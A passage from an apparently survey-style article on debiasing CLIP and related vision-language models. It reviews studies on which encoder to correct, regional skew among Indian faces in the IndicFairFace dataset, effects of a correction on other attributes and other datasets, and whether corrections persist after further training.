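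For PaliGemma2, a Google model that writes text, the pattern reversed, and changing the language part helped more. That part has about five times as many parameters as the image encoder, so it may have had more room to change. The better encoder to correct also varies among CLIP models. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (2026) found that correcting the text encoder reduced search skew more in ViT-B/16, while correcting the image encoder worked better in a high-resolution ViT-L/14. Correcting both gave less than the sum of the two effects. A developer would have to test each correction on the model they use.

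### "Indian person" within India

Most debiasing studies use broad groups, such as FairFace's seven, which can hide bias within a group. Mohsin, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *IndicFairFace*, collected pictures of 100 men and 100 women from each of India's 28 states and 8 union territories. Colour-altered copies double the total to 14,400 images.

When the collection was searched with phrases such as "Indian person", 45% to 50% of the top 500 results from OpenCLIP, SigLIP and MetaCLIP came from five of the 36 regions: Rajasthan, Uttar Pradesh, Tamil Nadu, Puducherry and Gujarat. An equal share for five regions would be 14%. Nagaland, Mizoram, Sikkim and several other regions, most of them in the north-east, appeared one to three times each, when an equal share would be about 14 pictures.

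The correction applied projection repeatedly. A linear classifier is trained to tell the states apart, the method removes the directions the classifier used, and a new classifier is trained on whatever information is left. After the correction, states such as Rajasthan and Uttar Pradesh each had 5% to 7% of the results, and the neglected regions had 2% to 3%. The ImageNet score of OpenAI's ViT-B/16 fell only slightly, from 68.3% to 68.1%.

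Mohsin and colleagues also simulated a recruiter who sorts applicants into "Indian candidate" and "foreign candidate". For people from Mizoram, OpenAI's ViT-B/32 chose "Indian" 23.5% of the time before the correction and 100% afterwards. The first figure is an example of how a search bias can become a labelling error. The second is hard to interpret because the reported results cover only Indian faces. A classifier that labelled everyone Indian would also score 100%, and one model, OpenVision, went from nearly 0% to nearly 100% in every region tested. Adding applicants from other countries would show whether the corrected models can still tell the difference.

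### Effects on other groups and attributes

Correcting one attribute may leave others unchanged or make them worse, and the several studies that have tested this disagree. Berg and colleagues trained their tokens only against gender, yet racial skew fell by 40%. However, the figures match the tokens trained with the adversary alone, which badly damaged retrieval. Returning the faces in a more random order would reduce every kind of skew, so this isn't good evidence that correcting for gender also reduces racial bias.

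*Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* compared a version of CLIP debiased by Berg and colleagues' method with OpenAI's model, which had a different architecture. The debiased model associated White people more strongly with "ambitious" and "rich" than OpenAI's model did, and Southeast Asian people less strongly. It also associated Middle Eastern men more strongly with "terrorist", but Middle Eastern women less strongly.

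*Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaner test by comparing the same CLIP embeddings before and after a correction. Removing ten age-related directions reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 94.7% to 55.5% on gender and from 71.4% to 30.8% on race. Removing ten gender directions left accuracy on race almost unchanged at 71.5%, so the attributes overlap unevenly. The paper also finds that, of the 100 embedding dimensions most informative about each attribute, gender and race share 37, while age and race share 20. The 20 is no evidence of overlap, because two random sets of 100 dimensions out of 512 would share about as many.

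Correcting several biases at once is possible but less effective than correcting one. When Zhang and colleagues corrected gender, age and race together, age skew fell from 0.657 to 0.649, but it fell to 0.608 when they corrected age alone. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) reports that, on a test with several biases at once, methods that relied on a language model to describe the biases did worse than a linear classifier with no correction.

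Lian and colleagues compared eleven earlier debiasing methods and found that none of them dealt with combined groups, such as Black women. Their own method can target a combination of attributes for removal, such as gender and skin tone.

### Effects on other pictures

In tests, a correction learned from one set of photographs usually works less well on another. Berg and colleagues' tokens lowered gender skew by 69% on FairFace, the dataset they were trained on, and by 37% on UTKFace. But a second measure of unevenness, which covers the whole ranking, rose by 17% on UTKFace. Tokens trained on UTKFace lowered the skew on FairFace by only 8%.

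Yeo and colleagues chose attention heads using the pictures of people at work, then ran searches on FairFace without further adjustment. Gender skew fell from 0.313 to 0.168 in ViT-B/16, but only from 0.301 to 0.262 in ViT-L/14 and from 0.133 to 0.120 in ViT-H/14. Calibrated projection raised the skew in ViT-H/14 to 0.178.

One reason may be that different parts of the embedding encode gender for different kinds of photograph. Zhao and colleagues found that only 40 of the 100 numbers in the embedding that best predicted gender on FairFace were also among the best 100 on FACET. A developer therefore needs to test a correction on pictures like those the system will process.

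### What the results should look like

Most of these scores define success as equal representation, which isn't always what a user wants. Berg and colleagues give the example of a search for a "19th century dockworker", where mostly male results would be accurate. Someone who types "female doctor" wants women, and removing gender from every query would drop that part of the request. Berg and colleagues restrict their tests to words such as "good" and "smart", which they think should be unrelated to any group.

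IndicFairFace raises the same problem. Uttar Pradesh has more than 200 million people and Lakshadweep fewer than 100,000, so few users would expect equal numbers from both in a search of India's photographs. But if a collection has equal numbers from every region, an even result means that a face from Lakshadweep is as likely to count as Indian as one from Uttar Pradesh, which is easier to defend. Experiments can measure how far a model is from a target, but people have to decide what the target should be.

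### Whether a correction survives further training

The least tested case is training a new model on a corrected CLIP. A correction can keep an attribute from showing up in CLIP's own labels but still leave it in the embedding. Zhao and colleagues replaced the 100 numbers in the embedding that best predicted gender with neutral values, and a newly trained linear classifier still recognised gender 94.0% of the time, compared with 94.7% before. If a developer's training examples linked gender with a job, a linear classifier could easily relearn that link. Removing ten directions from the embedding lowered gender recognition to 59.3%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, although a more flexible classifier might recover more.

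Yeo and colleagues came closer to a real test by combining their head correction with a classifier trained on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy with ViT-B/16 was 86.4%, compared with 72.3% for the same kind of classifier without the correction, so the correction still helped a trained classifier. But that classifier's training already gave extra weight to difficult examples. An ordinary classifier, which reached only 35.2% without the correction, might not have benefited.

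Results from other models give reason to doubt that debiasing CLIP also debiases the systems built on it. Reducing bias in RoBERTa before fine-tuning barely changed its errors on occupations, and FairCLIP lost more than half of its advantage on chest X-rays after further training. Captioning systems also have a connector between the image encoder and the language model, and training it may give the language model similar inputs whichever encoder is used. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* reduced bias in chat models by correcting their image encoders, though general performance fell somewhat. This suggests that the encoder affects a finished system's answers, but it doesn't show whether a corrected CLIP model would stay corrected if a developer trained a new connector on top of it.
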